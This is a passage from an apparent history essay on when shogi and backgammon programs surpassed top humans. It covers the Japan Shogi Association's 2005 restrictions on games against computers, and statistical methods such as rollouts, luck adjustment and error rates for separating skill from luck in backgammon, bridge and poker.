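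Program ratings help narrow down the date of superhuman play, although they come from games between programs and have no fixed relation to professional ratings. AlphaZero's result against Elmo corresponds to a lead of about 400 rating points, and Elmo had finished ahead of a newer version of Ponanza in the May 2017 championship. Even if Ponanza was only as strong as Sato, the Meijin, and Elmo only as strong as Ponanza, AlphaZero would have scored about 91% against Sato, assuming that rating differences between programs also hold against people. Programs were therefore probably level with the best humans by 2015 and superhuman by the end of 2017. Superhuman play may have come earlier, but the programs' losses in 2015 are evidence against that.

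Since then, the best programs have competed mainly with each other, so there is no direct measure of their lead over humans in 2025 or 2026. Takizawa (2024) reports in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)* that professionals who watched the 2024 world computer championship said the leading programs were beyond top professional level. The 2022 and 2023 champion, dlshogi, used a large network like AlphaZero's, while the 2024 winner used NNUE, so neither approach has proved clearly better.

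Games between the leading programs have also become longer and more often end in draws. Games in the finals averaged about 140 moves until 2017, but 175 to 190 from 2018 to 2024. One of the 140 games in the five finals up to 2013 was a draw, compared with 14 of 140 in the five up to 2024. In those last five finals, the player who moved first won 58% of the games that had a winner.

In the final league of the May 2026 championship, the first player's winning rate rose to 83.9%, according to Hiru News' *ai programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players*. Hisui, a first-time entrant, won the 55-program event. An eight-program league has only 28 games, so the exact rate is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase. One possible reason is that the programs now make so few mistakes that the second player seldom gets a chance to overcome its small disadvantage.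 Some people at the tournament worried that a program might eventually find a way for the first player to win every time.

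## Permission for shogi professionals to play computers

A reigning Meijin first played a program in public without a handicap in April 2017, about two years after the best programs probably caught up with the best humans. Such a game required the consent of the Japan Shogi Association, which had controlled its members' public games against computers since 2005.

### How professionals earn their living

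The Association is the professionals' own organization. In 2005 it had about 150 active and 35 retired players, all of them men, while about 50 women belonged to a separate league. Newspapers and other companies sponsor the title tournaments, and players receive prize money and a fee for each game. Akira Watanabe earned 32 million yen in prize money and 14.5 million in game fees from one successful defense of the Ryuo title in the 2000s.

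In a 2018 lecture, *What I Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the shogi professional Kazuki Kimura described two kinds of professional work, playing in tournaments and teaching amateurs. Sponsors and pupils pay largely because professionals are the best players, so a public loss to a program could cost the whole profession money.

### The 2005 rule

The Association did not object to computer shogi itself. In July 2005 it arranged for Gekisashi to play Watanabe and that year's challenger, Kimura, with each professional playing without a bishop. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(5)* (Takizawa, 2019) reports that Gekisashi lost to Watanabe and beat Kimura. Because of the handicap, a professional who lost could still claim to be the better player.

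On September 18, Takanori Hashimoto, a 5-dan professional, played the program Tacos without a handicap at a tournament in Komatsu. The Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST, 2005), where researchers had developed Tacos, called it the first public game of this kind. Tacos had some advantage until about the 80th move, and many amateurs in the audience expected it to win. Hashimoto then defended well, and Tacos lost after playing some strange moves.

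Less than a month later, the Association told professionals not to play programs in public without its permission. The Japan Times' *Shogi pros warned not to play computers* (2005) reported that the game in Komatsu had apparently caused a sense of crisis. Kazuyoshi Nishimura, one of the Association's directors, feared that a single loss could make people think professionals were weaker than the software. Its president, Kunio Yonenaga, gave a commercial reason for not accepting offers too easily: "A match with a computer has a market value of its own." The first defeat of a professional would draw the most attention.

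The Japan Times mentioned no specific penalty, but the Association has considerable power over its players. It once made a professional forfeit three games and then suspended him for three months for wearing his face mask below his nose. He sued for damages, including 268,000 yen in lost game fees, but a Japanese court ruled against him in October 2024. Few players would risk their income for an unauthorized game against a computer.

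Amateurs were free to play computers, and their games provided most of the evidence about programs in this period. Takizawa lists 41 games between programs and strong amateurs from 2005 to 2010. The programs won 25 of them, including 10 of the 11 played in 2010. He lists only two games against professionals from 2006 to 2010, one of them against a women's champion. He concludes that the best programs had reached the level of an average professional by 2010, and regrets that they did not play many more games against top professionals.

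### Who gave permission, and who paid

The Association granted its first exception within days, approving Moriuchi's handicap game against YSS. Daiwa Securities sponsored Watanabe's 2007 game against Bonanza.

The next match took more than two years to arrange. In the winter of 2007, members of the Information Processing Society of Japan came up with the idea of a match between a program and Yoshiharu Habu while out drinking. According to *Until We Delivered the Challenge* (Matsubara, Nakashima and colleagues, 2010), Yonenaga agreed in principle, but professionals play for a living, so the Society needed money for the match. The sponsor it had in mind declined, and the financial crisis of 2008 made others hard to find. Hideyuki Nakashima, who chaired the project, began to worry that the programs would become too strong before the match took place.

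On April 2, 2010, the Society's officers put on academic gowns and delivered a formal challenge to the Association, partly to attract sponsors. In the challenge, which TechWave (2010) printed, the Society said it had a program strong enough to compete with a Meijin. Yonenaga replied that the Society had a lot of nerve and named Ichiyo Shimizu, the women's champion, as its first opponent.

If the program won, it would play a male professional next, and if it lost, an amateur. The Association did not expect to send out the Meijin for about five years. Nakashima wrote that he wanted to beat Shimizu thoroughly to bring the Meijin out sooner. The Society's program, Akara, beat her, but the next professional to play a computer was Yonenaga, who had retired from competition.

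After watching Bonkras win the 2011 computer championship, Yonenaga offered to play it. The Association organized the match with the publisher Chuokoron-Shinsha and Dwango, the company behind the video site Niconico, according to Takizawa's *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)* (2020). The match was the first Denosen. Immediately after losing, Yonenaga announced that five professionals chosen by the Association would play five leading programs next time.

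| Match | Human side | Who chose the human side | Thinking time for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Watanabe, Ryuo | the Association gave permission | 2 hours |
| 2010 | Shimizu, women's champion | the Association | 3 hours |
| 2012 | Yonenaga, retired | Yonenaga volunteered | 3 hours |
| 2013 | five professionals | the Association | 4 hours |
| 2014 and 2015 | five professionals each year | the Association | 5 hours |
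| 2016 | Takayuki Yamasaki | he won the Eio tournament | 8 hours |
| 2017 | Amahiko Sato, Meijin | he won the Eio tournament | 5 hours |

From 2016 on, the best program played the winner of the Eio tournament, a new event open to all active professionals. Through this tournament, a reigning Meijin came to play a computer seven years after the Society's challenge, two years later than the Association had expected.

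The Denosen series ended with Sato's second loss in May 2017. That same month the Eio tournament became one of the major professional titles. After Sato, the Meijin, had lost both games, another match against a computer would probably have had much less market value.

### Match terms

The terms of the matches affected the results and changed almost every year. In 2013 programmers could use as much hardware as they could find. *Computer Shogi That Outscored Active Professionals* (2013) describes GPS Shogi running on hundreds of computers, mostly iMacs. In 2014 each program was limited to one processor.

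Practice was at least as important. Before the 2010 match, Takizawa warned that Shimizu would be at a serious disadvantage without experience against programs, and he hoped she would play practice games and learn how the programs worked. Yonenaga had much more help in 2012. Bonkras's developer gave him a computer with the program installed, and he played many practice games against it. He got the idea for his odd king move from Hoki, who told him that programs derived from Bonanza reacted strangely to it. The players had already drawn for colors, so Yonenaga knew he could use the move. Takizawa writes that Yonenaga seemed to be containing the program for part of the game, though he lost.

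For the 2014 games, programmers could not change their programs, even to fix faults, after the qualifying tournament ended on November 4, 2013. The first game was on March 15, so the professionals had more than four months to practice against the programs they would face. They still lost four of the five games.

The professionals did better in 2015, when faults such as Selene's trouble with an unpromoted bishop helped them win. Such faults can come from deliberate shortcuts. Bonanza, for example, skipped moves in which a rook or bishop entered the opponent's camp without promoting, because such moves hardly ever matter in real games. Takizawa thinks Hoki removed them by hand. An opponent is unlikely to notice such a gap when first playing the program, but may find it after months of practice against it.

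These terms make the results harder to interpret. A program's win over an opponent who had studied it for months is strong evidence of its skill, but a professional's win is weaker evidence about ordinary play, because the programmer could have fixed the fault it exposed before another game.

The organizers of the 2017 match also considered the human player when they set the time limits. Kimura explained that they thought three hours was a little short for a person and six hours too tiring, so they chose five, followed by one minute a move. Kimura thought this gave a human enough time to play at full strength, so the time limits are unlikely to explain Sato's losses.

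### The Society's 2015 statement

The Society set out in 2008 to beat a top professional, but ended the project in 2015 without having played one. *Declaration of the End of the Computer Shogi Project* (Matsubara, 2015) defined a top professional as a strong player who had held several titles, such as Meijin and Ryuo, over a period of years. Watanabe met that description, but he played Bonanza before the project began. Matsubara regretted that no such match had taken place since, but judged that the Society had in effect achieved its goal.

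Matsubara based this on programs having at least held their own against professionals since 2010, and on an analysis by Yoshiyuki Kotani indicating that they had caught up with the top players by February 2015. Matsubara used "caught up" to mean that a program would probably win more than half the games in a long series, though it might lose any one of them.

The February 2015 date must have been a projection, because Kotani had published his analysis in August 2014. In the two months after that date, professionals who did not meet Matsubara's definition of a top player beat the programs 3–2. Five games are too few to refute the projection, especially since programming faults decided some of them, but they don't support it either. The statement is best read as an informed estimate that programs and the best humans were about level in 2015.

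### The accusation against Hiroyuki Miura

By 2016 the Association also worried that its players might be consulting computers during games. Early that October it announced that players could no longer bring electronic devices to matches. They would have to leave their phones in lockers and stay in the venue until the game ended, according to the BBC's *Japan shogi players face smartphone ban* (2016). The Washington Times (2016) reported that players would also pass through metal detectors, that the rules would take effect on December 14, and that the Association would permanently expel anyone it caught cheating.

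On October 12, a few days after announcing the ban, the Association said Hiroyuki Miura would not play in the Ryuo title match, which was due to start three days later. Miura had lost to GPS Shogi in the 2013 Denosen. Officials had questioned him about suspected cheating, and he told the Asahi Shimbun (2016), "I have never cheated. It is a false accusation." He said he could not play while people had doubts about him. An independent panel reported in December 2016 that it had found no evidence of cheating. The Association apologized to him.

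The new rules are some evidence that programs had become strong, since there would be little reason to have them if a phone couldn't help a professional. But they don't prove that programs were superhuman, because even a weaker adviser can help a strong player by finding a checkmate or pointing out a blunder.

Professionals were already using programs openly outside their games. Watanabe said in 2012 that a computer sometimes found moves for him. Matsubara wrote that by 2015 professionals routinely used programs to analyze games and were increasingly adopting new moves that programs had played first.

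Viewers now also see the programs' evaluations. A commentary on one of Habu's title matches, translated by a University of Virginia student, explains the numbers in the corners of the screen. A plus sign marks the player who is ahead in the program's evaluation, and a score above 2,000 means that this player should win. Shiba and Noda note in *The Evolution and Forefront of Shogi AI* that the professionals' organization and two national newspapers, the Asahi and the Mainichi, use Shiba's program in their broadcasts.

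### How much the rule delayed the evidence

The effect on dating depends on which level of play is in question.

| Level | When programs probably reached it | First public win at that level | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average professional | 2010 | March 2013, against Shinichi Sato | about 3 years |
| Equal to the best human | 2015 | April 2017, against Amahiko Sato | about 2 years |
| Superhuman | about 2016 | April 2017, against Amahiko Sato | about 1 year |

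The first row relies on Takizawa's judgment and the second mainly on the Society's. The date in the third row comes from Floodgate, a server on which programs play each other. The highest rating there rose from 3626 in May 2015 to 3998 in May 2017, or about 186 points a year. If the best program was level with the best human in spring 2015 and gained on humans at that rate, it would have been 200 points ahead by about mid-2016. A player with that lead should score about 76%, which is enough to count as reliably stronger.

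This calculation is rough, because ratings from games between programs may not predict results against people. If programs took longer to pull ahead, they may have become superhuman only around the time of Sato's match, which would mean there was no delay. If they were already clearly ahead in early 2015, the delay was a little over two years, but the professionals' wins that spring make this less likely. A plausible range for the delay in shogi is zero to two years.

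The delay had other causes besides the Association's rule. The Society spent two years looking for money, and Habu never played a program in these matches, even after the Association began to allow them. In checkers, where Tinsley could resign his title to play, the federations' refusal delayed his match with Chinook by only about two years.

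## Separating skill from luck

If Ponanza and Sato had been equally strong at shogi, Ponanza would still have had a one in four chance of winning both games. A short match reveals even less in backgammon, Scrabble and bridge because, unlike in shogi, chance can make the side that played better lose. *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016) puts a master's chance of beating a beginner at only about 75% in a match to one point, but nearly 100% in a match to 11 or more. In OpenGammon's *Win Probability by PR Difference*, which draws on more than 3.3 million online matches, the better player's win rate in one-point matches ranges from 50% to 67%, depending on the difference in skill. For the same differences, the range in 13-point matches is 50% to 83%.

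### How many games it takes

Suppose a player's score varies from game to game with a standard deviation of σ. The average over n independent games then has a standard deviation of

standard error = σ / √n.

A player's observed average falls within 1.96 standard errors of their true average about 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

In backgammon σ is large, because players can double the stakes during a game, and a win counts twice if the loser has not taken off any pieces. Stig Eide had the commercial program JellyFish play 1,000 games against itself, and Woolsey (1995), in *1000 Jellyfishgames*, quoted the results:

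| Points won | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of games | 35.4% | 40.7% | 20.3% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Equal players average zero, so the variance is the average squared score, 8.3. The 16-point games account for 15% of that, though they made up only one game in 200. In *statistics*, Müller (1999) asked an online group how far luck could affect results. Gary Wong replied that he had found a variance of 8.4 in several hundred of his own games and suggested 9 as a rule of thumb, which gives a standard deviation of 3 points per game.

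| Games | Standard error (points per game) | 95% range for the total, equal players |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | −42 to +42 |
| 100 | 0.30 | −59 to +59 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | −186 to +186 |

To detect an edge of 0.1 points per game, 1.96 standard errors must be no more than 0.1, so

n = (1.96 × 3 / 0.1)² ≈ 3,460 games.

Even then, a player whose true edge is exactly 0.1 has only a 50% chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 7,000 games, or nearly 1,200 hours of play at six games an hour.

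### What the published results can show

The backgammon program TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM, played several series against leading players. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports the first three. The intervals below assume a σ of 3. They are approximate for the shorter series because Wong's model becomes reasonable only at around 50 games.

| Version | Games | Net points | Points per game | 95% interval |
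|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | −13 | −0.25 | −1.08 to +0.57 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | −7 | −0.18 | −1.14 to +0.77 |
| 2.1 (1993) | 40 | −1 | −0.03 | −0.95 to +0.90 |
| 3.1 (1998) | 100 | −8 | −0.08 | −0.67 to +0.51 |

All four intervals include zero, so none of these scores shows that either side was better. The first and third scores differ by only about a third of the standard error of that difference, so the apparent improvement across the first three could easily be chance. The scores do rule out a large gap between TD-Gammon and its opponents. Most commercial programs of the time lost well over a point per game to world-class players, and TD-Gammon was clearly better than that. Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played version 2.1, judged it to be within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans. Detecting a gap of 0.03 points from scores alone would take more than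 38,000 games.

The other well-known results are win counts. For each, the table gives the chance that a program no better than its opponent would do at least as well, and the range of true winning rates consistent with the result.

| Program and opponent | Result | Chance if the sides were equal | 95% interval for the true winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKG 9.8 against Luigi Villa, backgammon, 1979 | won 1 match | 50% | 3% to 100% |
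| Maven against Adam Logan, Scrabble, 1998 | won 9 games of 14 | 21% | 35% to 87% |
| Quackle against David Boys, Scrabble, 2006 | won 3 games of 5 | 50% | 15% to 95% |
| NooK against eight bridge champions, 2022 | won 67 sets of 80 | about 1 in 3 billion | 74% to 91% |

BKG 9.8 beat the world champion 7–1, which sounds decisive. But the score counts points in a match to 7, and a single game can be worth several points, so it is not like winning seven games out of eight. Tesauro gives Robertie's later estimate that BKG would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points per game to world-class players. By a rule that Eide recalled in the 1999 discussion, that is 150 to 200 rating points on FIBS, an online backgammon server. Its rating formula gives the weaker player in a match to N points a chance of

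1 / (1 + 10^(D√N / 2000)),

where D is the difference in ratings. For a match to 7, the answer is 35% to 39%. A program clearly weaker than Villa would therefore have won more than one such match in three. Hans Berliner, who wrote BKG, admitted in *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ* that both sides had made mistakes "but the dice favored the program". His own paper on the match, Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, lists three wins and one loss in matches between people and the last few versions of BKG. Equal players would do at least that well 31% of the time.

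*Scrabble*, a University of Alberta page, records Maven's win over Logan, one of the top-ranked players in the world. Sources usually give the score as 9–5, which makes it unlikely that Maven was much weaker than Logan but doesn't show that it was stronger. Quackle's 3–2 win is consistent with almost any difference in skill. A program that wins 55% of its Scrabble games in the long run would need to play about 380 to show that it is better than its opponent.

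NooK's result is the only one in the table that luck can't plausibly explain. NooK and the champions played the same cards, so neither side had better hands. The 80 sets are not fully independent, since only eight people played them, but NooK finished ahead of all eight. Even counting each champion as a single trial, that would happen by chance once in 256 times. However, NooK only played as declarer, without bidding or defending, and always in the same contract against computer defenders whose habits it could learn.

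### Rollouts

When games are scarce, analysts can judge single positions instead of whole matches. In a rollout, a program plays a position to the end many times with random dice and averages the results. To compare moves, it does this for each one, and the difference between the averages shows how much worse one move is than another.

Players used to do this by hand, and Montgomery (2000) complains in *Variance Reduction* that backgammon books relied on rollouts of a hundred games. With a σ of 3, such a rollout has a standard error of 0.3 points, too large to be useful for most decisions. Computers commonly play 1,296 games, or 36 × 36, so that every combination of the first two rolls comes up exactly once. Ignoring any effect of this balancing, the standard error would be 0.083 points for one position and 0.12 for the difference between two, which is still too large to confirm a mistake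 that loses a tenth of a point.

### Subtracting the luck

In early 1996, Fredrik Dahl's JellyFish 2.0 introduced a way to learn much more about the players' skill from each game. After every roll, the program estimates how lucky the roll was, and at the end of the game it subtracts the total luck from the result. The luck of a roll is the value of the position after it, minus the average value over all 36 possible rolls.

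Montgomery's example is a position near the end of a game. Blue wins at once by rolling doubles, which has a chance of 1/6. Otherwise White rolls, and wins with a chance of 3/4. Blue's true winning chance is therefore

1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4 = 37.5%.

If Blue rolls doubles, Blue's winning chance rises from 37.5% to 100%, so Blue's luck is +62.5. Any other roll lowers the chance to 25%, so the luck is −12.5. When White then rolls, Blue's luck is +75 if White fails to finish and −25 if White succeeds. Montgomery also tried much rougher values of +50, −10, +45 and −15 for the same four events.

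| What happens | Chance | Blue's result | Exact luck | Adjusted result | Rough luck | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rolls doubles | 4/24 | 100 | +62.5 | 37.5 | +50 | 50 |
| No doubles, White fails | 5/24 | 100 | −12.5 + 75 = +62.5 | 37.5 | −10 + 45 = +35 | 65 |
| No doubles, White finishes | 15/24 | 0 | −12.5 − 25 = −37.5 | 37.5 | −10 − 15 = −25 | 25 |

If the luck values are exact, adjusting the result of a single game for luck gives a player's true chance of winning, however the dice fall. In Montgomery's sample of ten games, Blue won five, so the raw estimate was 50%. Adjusting with exact luck values lowered the estimate to 37.5%, while adjusting with approximate values lowered it to 42%.

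The rough values are also right on average, because 4/24 × 50 + 5/24 × 65 + 15/24 × 25 = 37.5. The luck of a roll is its difference from an average, so it averages zero over all the rolls, and subtracting it doesn't change the long-run result. When Montgomery reversed the sign of every exact luck value, the average was still correct, but the results were so scattered that it took four adjusted games to match the precision of one ordinary game. With the rough values, one adjusted game gave as much precision as about eight ordinary ones, and he estimated about 25 for normal rollouts. At that rate, the standard error for comparing two moves with 1,296 games each falls from 0.12 to 0.024.

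The same subtraction can compare two players. Zare (2000) starts from the equation

final result − starting value = net luck + net skill.

An even game starts at zero, so net skill is the result minus the luck. Zare tried this on a game in which JellyFish beat another program, Snowie. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, JellyFish's luck came to +0.865, which left +0.135 for skill. An estimate from one game is still noisy, but this one is much closer to the truth than the raw result of +1, which would mean that JellyFish always wins.

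Zare also calculated how the method would affect the results of 25 one-point matches against a program that should win 60% of them. The program would win 12 or fewer about 15% of the time, and 18 or more about as often. Under assumptions Zare called plausible, the adjusted estimate would be between 14 and 16 wins 88% of the time.

Hidden cards make luck harder to estimate, but researchers have done it for poker. The method in *AIVAT* (2016) subtracts the luck of the deal and also averages over other hands that a player with a known strategy could have held. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), 5,000 hands adjusted this way are as informative as about 150,000 unadjusted ones. Luck can even hide which side is better. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) points out that the poker program Pluribus lost overall to professionals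 on the raw score of its main experiment, but came out ahead once the luck was removed.

### Errors per decision

The most common measure in backgammon today ignores the result completely. A program reviews each decision, finds the best play, and records how much equity the player gave up by choosing another. eXtreme Gammon, which has been on sale since 2009, turns this into a performance rating, or PR:

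PR = 500 × average equity lost per decision.

A backgammon player's performance rating (PR) measures the points lost to errors per decision, leaving out obvious decisions, so lower is better. A PR of 5 means losing a hundredth of a point per decision. Suppose each player faces 25 decisions that count in a game. A player with a PR of 3 gives up 0.15 points per game and a player with a PR of 5 gives up 0.25. Detecting that difference of 0.1 points from scores takes thousands of games. Errors vary far less from game to game than scores, which also depend on the dice. If the difference in errors had a standard deviation of 0.3 points per game instead of 3, about 35 games would be enough.

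In TD-Gammon's 40 games against Robertie, the program lost an estimated 0.163 points per game through its moves and 0.013 through its doubling decisions, based on rollouts. Robertie lost 0.188 and 0.081. TD-Gammon therefore gave up 0.093 fewer points per game in total. The score of the series could not reliably detect a difference that small, because it measured the gap between the players only to within 0.93 points per game either way.

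However, error rates compare each play with the best play against a perfect opponent. A player who steers toward positions that opponents handle badly may therefore win more than the error rate suggests.

### Duplicate deals

Bridge players limit the effect of luck by having several tables play the same cards. A pair's score counts only in comparison with the scores of other pairs who held the same cards, so good cards give no advantage. The two common ways of comparing scores are match points and international match points (IMPs).

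With match points, a pair gets one point for every pair it outscored, by any margin, with the same cards, and half a point for every tie. A pair that beats seven of ten others and ties one scores 7.5 out of 10, or 75%.

IMPs are mostly used in matches between teams of four. Each team has one pair play the North–South cards at one table and its other pair play the East–West cards of the same deal at the other. Suppose one team bids and makes a contract for nine tricks with no trumps, worth 400 points, while the other team wins the same nine tricks after stopping at the lowest no-trump bid, worth 150. A fixed scale converts the 250-point difference to 6 IMPs. The scale compresses large differences so that one disastrous deal cannot decide a long match. A difference of 500 points is worth 11 IMPs, and 1,000 points is worth only 14.

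Some luck remains, because a declarer may choose a line of play that works 75% of the time and still lose to one who chose a 50% line on the same cards. If the score difference between two teams had a standard deviation of 6 IMPs per deal, an edge of half an IMP per deal would take about 550 deals to detect.

Backgammon programmers can reduce the effect of luck by playing each sequence of dice twice, with the players switching sides the second time. Two identical programs will then tie. The benefit fades once different players choose different moves, because a roll that helps one position may hurt another.

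### When the judge may be wrong

Rollouts, luck estimates and error rates all depend on a program's evaluations. It seems circular to use them to classify moves as mistakes when the question is whether programs play better than people. Montgomery quotes Rob Maier making a similar complaint: "aren't we doing the rollouts because we don't really trust their evaluations?"

The objection has little force against luck adjustment, because the luck estimates still average zero when the program evaluates positions poorly. They do become noisier, but the noise shows up in the standard error. Jacobs and Montgomery discuss a position that JellyFish 2.0 evaluated so poorly that the adjusted results of a 72-game rollout varied more than the raw ones.

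Measuring luck this way requires two conditions. The first is that the average before a roll must come from the same evaluations as the value after it. In Zare's example, Snowie values a position at 0.2, although by its own evaluations half the rolls lead to +1 and half to −1. The luck of a good roll is then +1, not +0.8, because those values average zero. The second condition is that analysts must decide how to value positions before they see the games. Kim and Sandholm tuned position values to Pluribus's finished games and found every player winning by a huge margin, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By tuning the values in other ways, they could "prove" that the same player was a winner or a loser.

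Error rates are much more vulnerable to bias. A program that reviews its own play will find almost no mistakes, and it will favor people who play the way it does. In Zare's game, by Snowie's own error count, Snowie played better by 0.8 percentage points of winning chance, while the luck adjustment favored JellyFish by 6.8 points. Zare thought the biased count was probably closer to the truth in this case, because the luck adjustment is so noisy over a single game. Playing more games averages out that noise but doesn't remove the bias in the error count.

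Long rollouts are one remedy. A program that misjudges a position may still estimate its value accurately by playing it out many times, partly because both sides make similar mistakes that cancel. Tesauro and Galperin found that choosing moves by rollout cut a program's error rate, in some cases by a factor of five or more. Expert Backgammon did not play at expert level, but Tesauro reports that experts trusted its rollouts in most normal positions, though less for doubling decisions. However, more games can't correct a consistent mistake, so if a program plays a certain type of position badly, even a million games will give a precise but wrong estimate.

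A second program can catch some of those mistakes if it is about as good and makes different errors. Strong backgammon programs are close enough in strength. In one set of 1,000 matches, GNU Backgammon beat Snowie 511–489, and since the standard error on the number of wins is about 16, they may well have been equal. It is harder to know whether their errors differ, because most leading programs are neural networks that learned in similar ways.

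Exact tables are the only check that doesn't depend on a person's or program's judgment. GNU Backgammon can play and evaluate some endgame positions perfectly, so nobody can dispute the errors it finds there. The tables don't cover the complicated middle game, where most disagreements between people and programs used to arise. Together, these checks make a large bias in modern rollouts unlikely, but they can't settle a difference of a thousandth of a point.

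### What ratings add

A rating list is the simplest way to compare people with programs, but only if both appear on it and play each other. Checkers had such a list in 1996, with Chinook 80 points above the best living human. Shogi's Floodgate ratings cover only programs, and the evidence for superhuman play in Othello comes from matches.

Backgammon's PR scale can't show that programs are ahead of people, because it scores errors by a program's own judgment. eXtreme Gammon labels a PR between 0 and 2.5 as world champion level, and it converts a PR of 2.5 to an ordinary rating of 2162 and error-free play to 2240. The 78-point gap represents the program's lead only if its judgment is right. GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating*, with labels from "Awful!" to "Supernatural", has the same limitation, but the program also reports a luck-adjusted result that does not. Scrabble's tournament ratings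 come from games between people, so they don't place programs on the same scale.

Current bridge rankings that include a program are misleading. In *Has AI solved Bridge AI*, an online discussion from April 2026, a player reported that Argine, the program on the Funbridge app, ranked third in the world by match points, with an average of 70.61%, but 1,042nd by IMPs. The player suspected that people play somewhat worse on their phones than in official tournaments. Another could not recall Argine ever doing well in championships between programs. A third remembered that GIB, another bridge program, averaged in the high 50s against English club and tournament players. The average pair scores 50%, so this makes GIB better than a typical club player but not better than the best.

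## Self-taught evaluation in backgammon

Backgammon programs reached the level of the best players in the 1990s while looking only two or three ply ahead. In checkers, Chinook was searching at least 19 ply by 1992. Dice rolls create far too many possible positions for a backgammon program to search that deeply, so progress depended on the evaluation function, and the best evaluation functions came from self-play.

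### The cost of looking ahead

A player rolls before choosing a move, so the program starts with one known roll and about 20 ways to play it. Each further turn multiplies the number of positions by about 420, because there are 21 possible rolls and about 20 ways to play each. The times below assume the program examines 160,000 positions a second, Logistello's speed at Othello in 1997.

| How far the program looks | Positions | Time |
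|---|---|---|
| Its own play | 20 | under a thousandth of a second |
| The opponent's reply | 8,400 | 0.05 seconds |
| Its own next play | 3.5 million | 22 seconds |
| The opponent's next reply | 1.5 billion | 2.6 hours |

Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University chose backgammon for this reason. He had worked on chess programs, where search sometimes finds a good move that the evaluation function would have missed, which made it hard to tell how good the evaluation function was. In 1974 he began writing BKG, which did essentially no searching. It scored the position after each legal play and chose the play with the highest score.

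### BKG's gradual weights

The importance of a feature changes during a game, and a fixed weight can only reflect its average importance. Berliner first tried dividing the game into phases with different weights. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, early versions of BKG played badly even against weak players, and he noticed that the critical mistakes always came at the transitions between phases.

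Players number the points from 24 down to 1 in the direction they move, and the last six are their home board. Holding the 7 point, just outside the home board, is useful early on because it blocks the opponent, but it becomes a burden once the player's other pieces are home. Suppose a program values the 7 point at +6 until ten pieces are home, and at −4 from then on. Bringing the tenth piece home immediately lowers the program's evaluation by 10, so the program will put it off even when it is clearly the right play. Berliner called this the blemish effect.

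His solution was to change the weights gradually. BKG's score had the form

V = A1 × F1 + A2 × F2 + … + An × Fn,

where each F is a function of features of the position, and each A is a weight that depends on something that changes slowly, such as the stage of the game. If the value of the 7 point fell steadily from +6 to −4 while the other thirteen pieces came home, each piece would change it by only about 0.8 points.

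Multiplying two changing quantities can also create loopholes. Berliner's example was a program that minimizes suffering, measured as the intensity of pain times its duration, by ending the patient's life. He avoided these loopholes by fixing some quantities at their values in the current position, so that the program could not gain by changing them.

The gradual weights made a large difference. BKG 9.7 solved 66% of the problems in an intermediate textbook. BKG 8.0, which lacked gradual weights, had solved 45%, even though Berliner had used those problems to tune it. The later versions also scored about 62% against BKG 8.0. Berliner thought their additional backgammon knowledge, perhaps 15–20% more, could not explain the improvement.

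### The match with Luigi Villa

On July 15, 1979, BKG 9.8 played Luigi Villa in Monte Carlo for $5,000, winner take all. Villa had just become world champion after trailing 21–13 in the final, a match to 25 points (Robertie, 1980, *1979 Monte Carlo World Championship*).

The organizers had put BKG inside a robot that rolled around, occasionally spoke and bumped into things, so Villa may not have taken it seriously at first. Bookmakers offered 3 to 2 on the program and 1 to 2 on Villa. With the bookmakers' margin removed, these odds give the program about a 37% chance, close to what its later estimated strength implies. BKG won four of the five games and the match.

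Berliner then went through the games and concluded that Villa was certainly the better player. BKG had made at least eight plays that ranged from doubtful to obviously bad, though only one could have done much damage. It also accepted a double that experts thought it should have declined. Villa made no serious errors in moving his pieces, although most experts thought he was wrong to decline a double in the second game.

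Berliner also had BKG choose a play for each of Villa's 80 unforced moves. It chose the same play as Villa 51 times. Of its 29 other choices, one was clearly better than Villa's and seven were clearly worse. Berliner did not think he played well enough to judge the remaining 21.

BKG did make some impressive decisions. In the last game it was playing a back game, a strategy in which a player holds two points in the opponent's home board and waits for a late chance to hit a piece. After an unlucky double 2, BKG gave up this plan and prepared to run to avoid losing a double game, and the professionals watching approved.

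The win did not show that BKG had surpassed the best human players, because BKG was the weaker player and the match was short. Two months earlier, BKG 9.7 had lost in the third round of a tournament for intermediate players. Berliner believed that he was still slightly better than the program, although it suggested a better move than his about 5% of the time.

### From expert examples to self-play

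Gerald Tesauro replaced the handwritten evaluation function with a neural network. He first worked with Terrence Sejnowski on networks that learned from positions an expert had scored. The two reported an intermediate-to-advanced level of play in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*.

At IBM, Tesauro then wrote Neurogammon, which had one network for doubling and six for choosing plays at different stages of the game. He trained it on 400 games he had played against himself, treating his choice in every position as the best play. Neurogammon won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad and played at a strong intermediate level.

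A program that learns this way also picks up its teacher's mistakes. Tesauro pointed out that experts had changed their minds about many backgammon positions over the previous 20 years. His next program, TD-Gammon, learned from the results of games against itself instead.

The first version had 198 inputs. Eight inputs for each of the 24 points described how many pieces each player had there, and six more gave the pieces on the bar (those waiting to re-enter after a hit), the pieces already off the board, and whose turn it was. The next layer consisted of hidden units, each of which added up the inputs with its own weights and converted the total x to a number between 0 and 1:

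1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The output layer combined the hidden units in the same way to estimate the chances of each result. The conversion let the value of a piece depend on where the other pieces stood. For example, a trained network could score the 7 point as an asset early in the game and a liability later.

### One step of temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning adjusts each estimate toward the one that follows it. The idea is that the later estimate is usually more reliable, because the game is closer to its end. After each play, the training changes every weight in the network by

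w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × sum over k from 1 to t of λ^(t−k) × g(k).

The symbols have these meanings:

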